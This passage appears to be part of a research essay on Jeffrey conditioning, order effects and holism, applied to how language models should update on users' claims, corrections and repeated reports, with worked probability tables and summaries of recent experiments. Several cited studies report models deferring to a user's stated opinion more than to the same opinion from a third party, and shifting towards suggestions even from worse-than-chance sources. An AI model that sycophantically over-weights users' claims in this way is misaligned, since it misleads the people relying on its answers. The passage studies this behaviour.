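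Suppose that Alice changed her mind about the rain because she saw a fairly clear sky, and about RoboCop because she saw holes in his umbrella. Gyenis proves that any Jeffrey update on a finite partition is equivalent to ordinary conditioning on some fact, once we add enough propositions to describe such observations. If Alice and Bob had learned the same two facts, each would in effect have conditioned on both facts together, and they would agree. Since they disagree, they did not see the same sky and the same umbrella. Bob must have seen the clearer sky, because his probability of rain fell from 3/4 to 1/2, while Alice's fell only from 2/3 to 1/2.

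### What the defence costs

A drawback of this defence is that Jeffrey inputs no longer behave like ordinary evidence. The fact that a user wrote "it is B" is the same whatever the reasoner believed beforehand, so two reasoners can receive it at different points and we can ask whether they end up agreeing. But the evidence that "set red to 0.9" stands for depends on what the observer believed beforehand.

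A critic can therefore argue that the rule's defenders face a dilemma. If we test the rule on the inputs it actually takes, order matters. If we test it on experiences instead, order may not matter, but that is due to whatever process turned each experience into a suitable new credence, which Jeffrey's rule doesn't specify. The original argument still fails because its second premise is false. But the critic's new charge, that the rule is incomplete, is harder to answer than the charge that it gives wrong answers.

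Weisberg calls the missing part the inputs problem, the question of which partition's credences an experience should change, and to what values. Without an answer, the rule constrains almost nothing, because almost any change of credences fits it on some partition. Jeffrey thought that involuntary psychological processes supply the inputs, and that these are neither rational nor irrational. Weisberg disagrees, arguing that someone who smells strawberries and becomes more confident in Marxism is surely doing something wrong.

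Field's version of the rule offers a partial answer, because it assigns each experience a fixed Bayes factor. Pettigrew and Weisberg do something similar for testimony. They imagine a reader who is 40% confident that a candidate will win and then finds an equally competent and well-informed columnist who puts the chance at 80%. Averaging the two gives 60%. Multiplying the reader's odds of 2 to 3 by the columnist's odds of 4 to 1 instead gives 8 to 3, or about 73%.

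Whether order matters depends on which of these methods the reader uses. Suppose a second columnist puts the same candidate's chance at 20%. A reader who averages their current estimate with each columnist's goes from 40% to 60% and back to 40% if they read the optimist first, but from 40% to 30% and then to 55% if they read the optimist last. Multiplying the odds by 4 for the optimist and by 1/4 for the pessimist gives 40% in both orders, since the factors cancel.

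Pettigrew and Weisberg prove a more general result for opinions on two different questions, where the reader uses Jeffrey's rule to adjust all their other credences after each column. They consider methods that meet four conditions:

- Swapping the two people's opinions makes no difference.
- Two opinions of 50% combine to 50%.
- If one opinion is 50%, raising the other raises the result.
- The result doesn't jump when an opinion changes smoothly.

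Of these methods, only multiplying odds guarantees the same final credences in either order. Its proponents agree that a reader who can condition on the fact that the columnist said 80% should do that instead. Their method is for readers who have never considered how strong that evidence would be, or who would find the calculation too demanding.

Giving each experience a fixed factor creates another problem, which Daniel Garber raised against Field. If every look at the jellybean in the same dim light has a factor of 2.25, ten looks will raise an observer's probability from 0.1 to more than 0.99, even though the tenth look may show nothing that the first did not. How much an experience supports a belief depends on what the observer already knows, which a fixed factor does not account for.

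### Weisberg's dilemma

Philosophers call the general form of this idea confirmational holism. In Weisberg's strong version, for any experience and any belief it supports, there is a further proposition, called a defeater, that should affect how far the experience supports the belief. For example, someone sees what looks like a red jellybean and then notices that the lamps in the room are tinted red. The tint is an undercutting defeater because it removes the reason for thinking that the bean is red without being evidence that it is some other colour.

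Suppose seeing the bean raises the observer's credence that it is red from 0.1 to 0.9, a Bayes factor of 81. If they then notice the lamps, their credence should fall back to 0.1. If they notice the lamps first, seeing the bean should leave their credence at 0.1. Both orders should end at the same credence, but Weisberg argues that Jeffrey's rule cannot produce this result.

When the bean comes first, rigidity prevents the later news about the tint from having any effect. Before looking, the observer treats the lighting and the bean's colour as independent. Suppose the credence in a red bean is 0.1 and the credence in tinted lamps is 0.05. The credence in "red bean, tinted lamps" is then 0.005, and the credence in "other colour, tinted lamps" is 0.045. A Jeffrey update that raises red to 0.9 multiplies the credence in every possibility with a red bean by 9 and divides the rest by 9, so these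 two credences become 0.045 and 0.005. Red is now nine times as likely as not under tinted lamps, just as it is under normal lamps, so learning about the tint leaves the observer's credence in red at 0.9.

When the lamps come first, the observer can give the sight of the bean the same factor of 81 or, as a holist would, a factor of 1. With a factor of 81, they end at 0.9 in both orders, but they treat the bean's appearance as strong evidence even though they know that the lamps are misleading. With a factor of 1, they stay at 0.1, whereas they end at 0.9 when the bean comes first. A factor between 1 and 81 would not make the orders agree either, because by Wagner's theorem two updates like these can commute only if each has the same Bayes factor in both orders. A follower of Jeffrey's rule must therefore give up either commutativity or holism.

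Ordinary conditioning faces a version of the same dilemma. Weisberg argues that conditioning on "the bean looks red" instead of "the bean is red" doesn't help, because that belief has defeaters too. The observer might learn from a neurology lab that they are a poor judge of their own colour experiences.

### Answers to the dilemma

In *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, Wagner (2011) replies that Weisberg applied the rule to the wrong partition. Rigidity fails on that partition because seeing the bean ought to change the credence in tinted lamps conditional on the bean's colour. Wagner argues that on a suitable partition, later defeaters work as Weisberg demands.

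Miller (2020), in *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning*, describes such a partition. Its members are combinations of the belief and its possible defeater, which here means red or not red, with tinted or normal lamps. The sight of the bean can then change the credences among the possibilities with normal lamps and leave the rest alone:

| | Before looking | After looking | After noticing the tint |
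|---|---|---|---|
| Red, normal lamps | 0.095 | 0.855 | 0 |
| Other colour, normal lamps | 0.855 | 0.095 | 0 |
| Red, tinted lamps | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Other colour, tinted lamps | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.9 |

The credence in red rises from 0.1 to 0.86 and then returns to 0.1. If the observer notices the tint first, the credence stays at 0.1 throughout. Jeffrey's rule is consistent with holism after all, but Miller concedes that most of the interesting reasoning now happens when the observer chooses the new credences, before the rule applies, which is the inputs problem again.

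Schwarz (2013), in *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, adds that the partition would have to cover the lighting, the state of the observer's eyes, whether they are dreaming and so on. Jeffrey's rule was appealing partly because it did not require observers to write down the exact sentence that an experience teaches, which nobody could do. Writing down such a detailed partition is not much easier.

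Gallow (2014), in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, agrees with Weisberg about Jeffrey's rule and proposes a different one. The new rule divides the reasoner's credence among background theories, conditions within each theory on what the experience would teach if that theory were true, and adds up the results. In Gallow's example, Sabeen sees a cube that looks red. Before looking, she thinks the cube is equally likely to be red or green, and she has a credence of 0.9 that the lighting is normal and 0.1 that it is a trick light, which can make the cube look any colour. She learns that the cube is red if the lighting is normal, and nothing about its colour if it is a trick light. Her new credence in red is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and if she later discovers the trick light, it returns to 0.5.

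Gallow's rule does not always commute either when it is applied one experience at a time. His remedy is for Sabeen to keep her original credences, collect all her evidence, and apply the rule once to the whole collection, which has no order. The basic version also doesn't let any experience change her credences in the background theories, a weakness that Gallow acknowledges and Miller presses. If trick lights usually made things look red, a red-looking cube should make Sabeen suspect a trick light, so Gallow extends the rule to allow for that. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, develops another Jeffrey-style rule that abandons rigidity, for cases where learning that something is true also changes our view of what makes it true.

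In Sabeen's case, ordinary conditioning on "the cube looks red" would also have given 0.95 and then 0.5. Gallow grants this, but he points out that someone might have slipped Sabeen a drug that makes her misjudge how things look to her, and conditioning on how the cube looks cannot allow for that. The disagreement is therefore about whether there is a level of evidence that no background belief can undermine, which for perception is an old and open question in philosophy. A chat assistant is in a simpler position. The exact words of each message are part of its input, so it has little reason to doubt that a message is there, even though it may well doubt whether the message is true or sincere.

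### A claim and a late admission

Weisberg's dilemma has a counterpart in conversation. Suppose one user writes "it is B" and then admits to having guessed, while another admits to guessing before writing "it is B". As before, the model starts with a credence of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and a user writes "it is B" with probability 0.6 if B is correct and 0.15 if A is.

Those probabilities can arise from a mixture of two kinds of user. Suppose half of users have checked the answer and write "it is B" with probability 0.95 if B is correct and 0.05 if A is. The other half are guessing and write it with probability 0.25 whichever answer is correct. Averaging the two groups gives the original 0.6 and 0.15. Suppose also that only guessers admit to guessing, and that they are equally likely to admit it whichever answer is correct and whichever one they named.

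Conditioning on the first user's messages gives these credences:

| Correct answer and type of user | Start | After "it is B" | After the admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, checked | 0.40 | 0.083 | 0 |
| A, guessed | 0.40 | 0.417 | 0.80 |
| B, checked | 0.10 | 0.396 | 0 |
| B, guessed | 0.10 | 0.104 | 0.20 |

When the claim comes first, it lowers the model's credence in A to 0.5, and the admission of guessing restores it to 0.8. The claim also creates the connection that Weisberg found missing, between whether the user guessed and which answer is correct. Before the claim, guessing was equally likely whether the answer was A or B. Afterwards, the model's credence that the user guessed is 0.83 if the answer is A and 0.21 if it is B, so an admission of guessing favours A. When the user admits to guessing first, the admission leaves the credence in A at 0.8. The claim that follows doesn't change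 it either, because a guesser is as likely to write "it is B" when it is false as when it is true.

A model that tracked only its credences in A and B, and attached a fixed factor to each message, could not do this. The claim would have a factor of 1/4 for A. The admission would have a factor of 1, because on its own it says nothing about the answer. Such a model could also try to be more discerning and ignore a claim from a user who has already admitted to guessing, but it would still have no way to withdraw the factor it had applied to a claim that came earlier. The table shows the credence in A at each step:

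| Method | Claim, then admission | Admission, then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed factor for each message | 0.80, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.50 |
| Fixed factors, but claims after an admission ignored | 0.80, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
| Conditioning on both messages | 0.80, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |

Fixed factors give the same result in both orders, but it is wrong because a guess has moved the model's probability from 0.8 to 0.5. Ignoring claims that follow an admission corrects the result in only one order, which creates an order effect. Only conditioning on both messages gives 0.8 in both orders.

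It does so even though the Bayes factors for A and B differ between the orders. The claim's factor is 1/4 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, while the admission's is 1 when it comes first and 4 when it comes second. Wagner's test of sameness would class these as different lessons, although the messages are word for word the same. The conflict disappears on the finer partition of four possibilities, where, in either order, "it is B" multiplies the credences by 0.05, 0.25, 0.95 and 0.25 before rescaling, and the admission eliminates the two possibilities in which the user checked.

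Whether order dependence is a flaw in Jeffrey's rule therefore depends on what "the same input" means. If it means the same new credence, order matters, but Lange and Wagner give good reasons to reject that standard. If it means the same Bayes factor on the same partition, order makes no difference. An experiment that swaps two messages, however, keeps the text the same, and neither standard applies to text until someone specifies what the reader should infer from it, including about the person who wrote it.

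## Which order effects would be coherent in a conversation?

Suppose a model has credences of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and a user writes "I'm 90% sure it's B". Both updating rules need a number as input, but it isn't obvious what kind of input the 90% is. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, ask how to interpret such informal statements and whether successive revisions should commute. The questions are connected because the interpretation determines how the model should update when a second user disagrees.

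### Three readings of "I'm 90% sure it's B"

The model could adopt the user's probability as its own. This is a Jeffrey update, and it would set B to 0.9 and A to 0.1 whatever the model's starting credences. The model could instead take the 90% as the strength of the user's evidence, a Bayes factor of 9 to 1 for B. The odds of B would then rise from 1/4 to 9/4, which is a credence of 0.69. Or it could treat the sentence as a fallible person's report and estimate how often people who write this are right. If they are right 80% of the time on two-option questions, the report has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the credence in B rises to 0.5.

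Adopting a reported probability can give a very different answer from combining it with the prior. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, gives the example of a medical test for a disease that 1% of people have. The test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% sure that it is positive. If they adopt 80% as their new credence in a positive result, the chance of disease is 12%. If they instead treat the 80% as evidence to combine with the prior, which is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method, the chance is 3%. Jacobs describes adoption as correcting a belief and Pearl's method as improving it, and admits that it is often unclear when to use which.

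How the model should update on a user's claim depends largely on what evidence the 90% already reflects. Suppose the user started with the same credence of 0.2 in B, knows everything the model knows, and then found further evidence. To move the user from odds of 1/4 to odds of 9, that evidence must have had a Bayes factor of 36. Multiplying the model's own odds by 36 also gives 0.9, so the model should adopt the user's number. If the user instead started at even odds and has evidence independent of the model's, the factor is 9 and the model should arrive at 0.69. Both cases assume that the user reasons well and reports honestly. The third reading is the most general because it drops that assumption, and it is the only one that starts from what the model knows for certain, which is what the user wrote.

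Language models do not seem to interpret a stated probability in one consistent way. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open-weight models a probability that a coin lands heads. Some prompts presented it as the report of a source with a stated track record, and others as an instruction to assume that probability. They then added new coin tosses and measured how many tosses the stated probability was worth. A Bayesian would discount the report according to the source's reliability, but would never move from a probability they had been told to treat as exact regardless of observations. That instruction is stricter than a Jeffrey input, which a later input can replace. In one comparison, two wordings of the final question had the same correct answer, but the same reported probability was worth 54 tosses under one wording, and no evidence moved it under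 the other. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that a model treats "90%" in a particular way, or that it does so consistently throughout an experiment.

### What a report is worth

Under the third reading, the model needs a likelihood ratio for the report. Suppose a question has K options, and a source names the correct one with probability r and otherwise picks evenly among the K − 1 wrong ones. If B is correct, the source names B with probability r. If some other option is correct, it names B with probability (1 − r) / (K − 1). The likelihood ratio for B against any other option is therefore

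r (K − 1) / (1 − r)

With r = 0.7 and four options, this is 0.7 × 3 / 0.3 = 7. A model with credences of 0.7 in A and 0.1 in each of B, C and D would multiply the weight of B by 7, making it equal to that of A. After rescaling, A and B each have a credence of 0.44, and C and D each have 0.06.

The number of options matters because more options give a source more ways to be wrong. With two options, the same 70% accuracy gives a ratio of only 2.33. A source that is right 25% of the time on a four-option question does no better than guessing, so its ratio is 1. With two options and r = 0.9, the ratio is 9, so the second and third readings of "I'm 90% sure" agree when the user's confidence matches how often they are right.

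Real sources seldom spread their errors evenly, and a single number for how far to trust a source cannot show which mistakes it tends to make. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the general version, in which the ratio depends on how likely the source is to make each particular mistake. Suppose a source is right 70% of the time. When the answer is A, it names B 28% of the time, because the two are easy to confuse. When the answer is C, its errors are evenly spread, so it names B 10% of the time. The claim "it's B" then favours B over A by a factor of only 0.7 / 0.28 = 2.5, but favours B over C by a factor of 7. It also favours A over C, by a factor of 2.8.

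The formula gives a benchmark for a single message. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, used it to test two small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, on four-option questions. Each prompt contained a suggested answer and the accuracy of its source, from 0% to 100%. As the stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the log-odds of the suggested answer should rise by 5.89. They rose by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models also moved towards the suggestion when the source was no better than chance, and even when it was worse than chance and should have moved them away. In the main experiment, "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" raised the log-odds by at least 2 on average, which multiplies the odds by at least 7.4. Under the formula, a rise of 2 would be correct for a source that is right 71% of the time.

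These models respond to reliability, but far too weakly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) likewise reports that models follow a claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source rises, including when the claim challenges an answer they have already given. Guo and colleagues also found that the average shift in log-odds was nearly the same whether the suggested answer started at a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. That fits multiplying the odds by a fixed factor much better than adopting a particular probability. Adopting 0.9 would shift the log-odds by 4.4 from a starting probability of 0.1, but by only 0.8 from 0.8.

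Jhang found that in seven configurations, introducing a sentence with "someone said" both weakened its effect and made models more likely to move in the wrong direction. A simple discount for an unreliable source would shrink the update without reversing it.

### When order is irrelevant

Once a message counts as a report, ordinary conditioning applies to the whole conversation. For two answers X and Y and two messages m₁ and m₂, the final odds are

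P(X) / P(Y) × P(m₁, then m₂ | X) / P(m₁, then m₂ | Y)

The prior odds are the same whichever message comes first. A Bayesian therefore ends with the same credences in both orders if and only if "m₁, then m₂" and "m₂, then m₁" have the same likelihood ratio for every pair of initially possible answers. The factors for the individual messages can still differ between the two orders, as they did for the claim and the admission of guessing in the previous section.

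Claims from two independent strangers pass this test. Suppose Ana says B and Ben says A, neither has seen the other's message, and a coin toss decides whose message the model sees first. If X is the correct answer, the probability of seeing Ana's claim and then Ben's is ½ × P(Ana says B | X) × P(Ben says A | X). The reverse order has the same probability. This holds even if Ana is much more reliable than Ben, as long as her reliability doesn't depend on whose message comes first. Kawada and Kellis state the same result for any sources that are independent given the answer.

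That conclusion depends partly on the coin toss. Suppose instead that a help desk always asks its senior technician first, and the model knows this. The senior technician is right 90% of the time and the junior one 60%, so on a two-option question their claims have factors of 9 and 1.5. In the order "B, then A", the odds of A go from 4 to 4 × 1.5 / 9 = 0.67, a credence of 0.40. In the order "A, then B", they go to 4 × 9 / 1.5 = 24, a credence of 0.96. The evidence therefore supports a primacy effect this large.

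### Why a correction should produce recency

A single speaker who writes "it's B" and then "I misspoke, it's A" fails the test for a different reason. Suppose the user believes the correct answer 80% of the time, accidentally types the wrong letter in 5% of conversations, and always corrects the slip. The user produces this sequence only if they believe A and slip, which has probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 if A is correct and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 if B is correct. The sequence therefore favours A by 4 to 1. By the same reasoning, "it's A" followed by "I misspoke, it's B" favours B by 4 to 1. The final credences are 0.94 and 0.5, the same as when the model ignores the withdrawn claim, as in the opening example. The slip rate cancels, so these figures don't depend on how common slips are.

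The model does need the slip rate to calculate its credence in A before the correction arrives. Once slips are included, the probability that the user says "it's B" is 0.23 if A is correct and 0.77 if B is, so the claim lowers the credence in A from 0.8 to 0.54. The correction must then have a Bayes factor of about 13 to raise the credence to 0.94, because it has to cancel the earlier claim as well as support A. A lone claim for A from the same user would have a factor of only about 3.3. An experimenter would see the second message move the model far more than the first, and might mistake this for a bias towards recent text.

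People also change their answers without explanation. Suppose half of the users who do so are correcting themselves, with the same 80% accuracy, and half are guessing both times. The sequence "B, then A" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86 for A, and "A, then B" has the same ratio for B. The model should finish at 0.88 after the first sequence and 0.68 after the second. It should still give more weight to the later claim, but the gap between the two orders is 20 points instead of 44.

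### When the model is learning whom to trust

In these examples, the model knows how reliable each kind of speaker is, but usually it has to work that out from the same messages. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes a listener who hears someone say that the Earth is flat. The listener becomes slightly more confident that the Earth is flat and also comes to consider the speaker less reliable.

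Learning about a speaker doesn't by itself make order matter. Suppose A and B start out equally likely, and a user is equally likely to be 90% accurate or to be flipping a coin. The user's accuracy stays the same throughout, and the user makes three claims: B, B and A. If B is correct, an accurate user produces these claims with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. If A is correct, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. A coin-flipper produces them with probability 0.125 in either case. The two kinds of user are equally common, so the credence in B is

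(0.081 + 0.125) / (0.081 + 0.125 + 0.009 + 0.125) = 0.206 / 0.340 = 0.606

Changing the order of the claims only rearranges the factors within each product, so the result is 0.606 in every order. The test doesn't require the claims to be independent, and they aren't, because they all come from one user of unknown accuracy.

An order effect appears if the reasoner keeps trust and belief as two separate numbers. Let b be its credence in B and t its credence that the user is accurate. When a claim for B arrives, this agent makes two calculations from its current values:

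- The odds of B are multiplied by (0.9t + 0.5(1 − t)) / (0.1t + 0.5(1 − t)).
- The odds that the user is accurate are multiplied by (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b)) / 0.5.

For a claim for A, the first factor is inverted, and b and 1 − b change places in the second.

When the claims come in the order B, B, A, the first has a factor of 0.7 / 0.3 and raises b from 0.5 to 0.7. Trust stays at 0.5, because the agent had no opinion to judge the claim against. The second claim for B has the same factor and raises b to 0.845. It agrees with what the agent already believes, so trust rises to 0.569. The final claim for A lowers b to 0.671 and trust to 0.372.

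With the order A, B, B, the first claim lowers b to 0.3 and the second returns it to 0.5. The second claim also contradicts the agent's current belief, which lowers trust to 0.405. The last B therefore comes from a less trusted user and raises b only to 0.662:

| Claims so far | Exact credence in B | Separate numbers: credence in B | Separate numbers: trust in the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
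| B | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| B, B | 0.803 | 0.845 | 0.569 |
| B, B, A | 0.606 | 0.671 | 0.372 |
| A | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| A, B | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.405 |
| A, B, B | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.405 |

The agent with separate numbers loses the connection between the two questions. After one claim for B, an exact reasoner has a credence of 0.64 that the user is accurate if B is correct, but only 0.17 if A is correct. If A is correct, the user is probably flipping a coin, so a second claim for B is not very surprising and its factor is only 1.75. The agent with separate numbers doesn't keep these conditional credences, so it applies a factor of 2.33 again.

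Statisticians call this shortcut assumed-density filtering. After each observation, the method replaces the exact credences with the closest member of a simpler family. *Streaming Variational Inference for Bayesian Nonparametric Mixture Models* (2014) explains that if the simpler family treats the unknowns as independent, the best choice is to keep the separate credence in each one, as this agent does. *Expectation Propagation* (2014) identifies dependence on the order of the data as the method's weakness. An example in *Expectation Propagation for approximate Bayesian inference* (2013) has much the same structure as the trust problem. Some observations carry information about an unknown quantity, others are unrelated clutter, and the method uses its current estimate to tell them apart.

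A Bayesian's latest credences summarise everything learned so far. The economics paper *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) calls this property prior sufficiency and tests it alongside order independence. The trust example goes wrong because the two separate credences are not a sufficient summary, whereas the four joint credences in the answer and the type of user are. A language model doesn't need to compress the history in this way because its input contains the whole conversation, but an assistant that works from a summary of earlier conversations may have to.

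The size of the order effect is also a poor measure of the agent's error. The agent's two results differ by less than one percentage point, yet both are about six points too high. Researchers who compared only the two orders could conclude that this agent was almost perfectly Bayesian.

### Repeated claims

The three readings differ even more sharply on repetition than on order. Adopting the same number a second time has no further effect, while applying a fixed factor of 9 twice multiplies the odds by 81. If the claim is a report, the value of the second statement depends on how much it could have differed from the first, so a forwarded copy adds nothing, while a statement from a second stranger who had no contact with the first multiplies the odds by the full factor again.

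Most repetition falls between these extremes, and Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated its value exactly for a simple case. A source forms an opinion on a two-option question and sends three reports, each of which may garble that opinion. Every report is correct 65% of the time. What varies is the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source. When all three reports agree, they are worth this many independent reports:

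| Correlation between reports | Value of three agreeing reports | Credence in their answer, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the value of repetition. Shao and colleagues gave four models six reports from two such sources, along with the parameters needed to calculate the answer, and asked for a probability. They then added an instruction to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their mean squared distance from the exact answer rose by 0.044. Following the instruction would add almost exactly that much error to a correct answer, so their answers without it must have been very close to correct. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made answers worse when the reports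 were independent and better when they were copies. Strong models can evidently weigh dependent reports when the dependence is stated in the prompt, but a user who repeats a claim in an ordinary chat supplies no such parameters. A challenge such as "are you sure?" is even harder to weigh because it doesn't name an answer.

### Predictions and the controls they require

The readings can be compared on the two-option question, with a starting credence of 0.8 in A. Suppose each user writes "I'm 90% sure", and that users who write this are in fact right 80% of the time:

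| What the claim is taken to be | Credence in A after "B, then A" | Credence in A after "A, then B" | Credence in A after one claim for B, then a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probability to adopt | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| A fixed Bayes factor of 9 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.31, 0.05 |
| Reports from two independent strangers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50, 0.20 |
| Reports from one user, who withdraws the first claim if the two conflict | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.50, then between 0.50 and 0.20 |

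The top two rows apply earlier results. The later of two Jeffrey inputs on the same question overrides the earlier one, while fixed likelihood ratios give the same answer in either order. The last row assumes that a repeated claim adds more evidence than a copy would but less than a new independent report would.

A recency effect alone is therefore weak evidence of an error, because it appears both when a model adopts each new number and when it correctly interprets a correction. To tell whether an order effect is an error, an experiment has to remove the legitimate reasons for order to matter. The prompt should attribute the claims to different people and state that neither saw the other's message. Otherwise, the model may reasonably treat the later claim as a correction or a reply. The prompt should also state that the order is random, because a model that isn't told the messages were shuffled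 might infer that the better-informed person spoke first or that the later message is more up to date.

Every question has to appear in both orders, and each speaker should make each claim equally often. If the professor always says A and the student always says B, a difference between A and B could be due to the speakers.

The experiment also needs a baseline for each message alone. Adding the log-odds shifts from the two single messages predicts where the model should end after both. In the third row of the table, the shifts cancel, so the prediction for either order is 0.8. A model that ended at 0.65 in both orders would show no order effect but would still fail this check, like the agent that stored trust separately. The baselines also reveal a model whose answer never changes in response to users, which would pass any test of order. They also help identify adoption, because a model that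 adopts each number ends in the same place after "B, then A" as after "A" alone.

Repetition should be tested separately, by comparing a second claim from the same person with one from a new, independent person. If both shift the model's answer equally, the model is either treating the repeated claim as new evidence or giving the independent one too little weight, and the single-message baseline shows which.

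### A benchmark from the model's own probabilities

These controls don't settle how far a claim should move the model when nobody has stated the speaker's reliability. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) gets the missing numbers by asking the model, in separate prompts, for its probability that an outcome X will occur, the probability of evidence E if X is true and if X is false, and the probability of X given E. Bayes' theorem uses the first three answers to calculate what the fourth should be. If the first three match the opening example (0.2 for B, and 0.6 and 0.15 for the evidence if B is true and if it is false), the fourth should be 0.5. A model that answers 0.65 has over-updated by 15 percentage points relative to its own stated probabilities.

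The tasks were forecasting how conversations would end, judging the morality of actions, and judging whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. To measure sycophancy, Atwell and colleagues asked for the final probability in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party who believes X, and with the user as the believer. The third party serves as a control, since any extra shift for the user cannot come from the mere fact that somebody holds the opinion. For the six models without extra training, asked directly for a single estimate, the main results were:

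| Model | Error with no opinion in the prompt | Log-odds shift from no opinion to the user's opinion | Log-odds shift from a third party's opinion to the user's | Change in error from no opinion to the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.307 | 1.161 | 1.163 | +0.059 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.293 | 0.551 | 0.624 | +0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.454 | 0.641 | 0.351 | −0.032 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.257 | 0.294 | 0.201 | +0.016 |
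| GPT-4o mini | 0.197 | 0.398 | 0.075 | −0.012 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.269 | 0.152 | 0.069 | +0.004 |

The error is the root mean square distance between the stated probability and the one Bayes' theorem requires. Every model had an error of at least 0.197 before anyone expressed an opinion, which is far from consistent. All six models also gave the user's opinion more weight than the same opinion from a third party, by a factor of only 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.2 for the smallest Llama.

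The user's opinion had little effect on the overall error because it reduced the error in some cases and raised it in others. It raised the error by 0.032 to 0.213 when the model had already moved too far towards X, and reduced it by 0.087 to 0.355 when the model had not moved far enough. The increase follows partly from how the first group was defined, since it contains only cases where the estimate was already too high and then rose further.

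The method does not fully test whether a model gives a claim its proper weight. The Bayesian answer uses the evidence E but not the opinion, so if the model had already used E correctly, any movement towards an informative opinion counts as inconsistent. An experimenter can fix this by treating the claim itself as evidence and asking the model how likely the user would be to say "it's B" if B were correct, and how likely if A were. The questions about a second message must include the first message, because a correction from the same user and a contradiction from a stranger have different likelihoods. Repeating this for both orders gives two final credences that follow from the model's own numbers, and the difference between them is the order effect the model should show. This test checks consistency, not accuracy, so a model whose stated likelihoods are wrong can still pass. But a model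 fails if it rates two strangers' claims as independent and equally reliable and then sides with whoever spoke last.

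## When claims conflict, does the earlier or the later one win?

A direct test would give a model two conflicting messages from different users in separate turns, then repeat the conversation with the messages swapped. The only published experiment of this kind seems to be a two-message one by Kawada and Kellis, which bears more directly on the choice between updating rules than on this question. The closest other evidence comes from experiments that put all the items into one prompt, and from one that reveals the evidence in a trial in stages. When two sources in a prompt contradict each other, the later one usually has more influence. There are exceptions, but the clearest ones are small.

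### A user against a document

*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* covers 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday life, and from a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, which has grade-school maths problems. Each prompt began with up to two claims, such as "The answer is bank, I assume" and "The answer is department store, documents say", followed by the question and its options. The model replied with a letter. If the model had answered wrongly without any claims, a wrong claim repeated that answer; otherwise, it named the wrong option to which the model had given the highest probability.

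The experimenters estimated how much each source multiplied the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on CommonsenseQA, already knowing the answer multiplied the odds by about 70, a correct claim from the user by 7.9 and a correct claim from a document by 10.5. Each source's share of influence is its multiplier divided by the sum of all three, which gives 79% for the model's own knowledge, 9% for the user and 12% for the document.

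The median shares across the 27 models depended heavily on order:

| Questions and order | User's share | Document's share | Share of the model's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, document first | 29.1% | 21.7% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA, user first | 19.9% | 35.8% | 40.1% |
| GSM8K, document first | 28.1% | 19.9% | 38.6% |
| GSM8K, user first | 16.6% | 38.0% | 38.0% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't sum to 100%. In every row, the source that came second has a larger share than the one that came first.

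Position seems to have mattered more than the type of source. On CommonsenseQA, the document's median share was 0.75 times the user's when the document came first and 1.80 times when it came second. If these ratios combine an advantage for documents with an advantage for coming second, the advantage for documents is √(0.75 × 1.80) ≈ 1.16 and the advantage for coming second is √(1.80 / 0.75) ≈ 1.55. On GSM8K, the same calculation gives 1.27 and 1.80. These figures are rough because they treat medians as if they belonged to a single model.

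The shares probably understate how much order matters when claims conflict. Each calculation pools nine kinds of prompt, and the claims contradict each other in only two of them. Five contain at most one claim, so they are the same in both orders, and the claims agree in the other two.

The earlier claim still has some effect, however. The experimenters also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each prompt moved the model's probabilities from their values with no claims. On CommonsenseQA, a correct claim from the user moved them by 1.63 bits on its own, and a wrong claim from a document by 5.65 bits. If the models had followed whichever claim came second and ignored the other, the average over the two orders would have been (1.63 + 5.65) / 2 = 3.64 bits. The measured average was 2.05 bits. When the document was right and the user wrong, the average would have been 3.09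 bits, but the measured one was 1.70, so the two claims evidently cancel in part.

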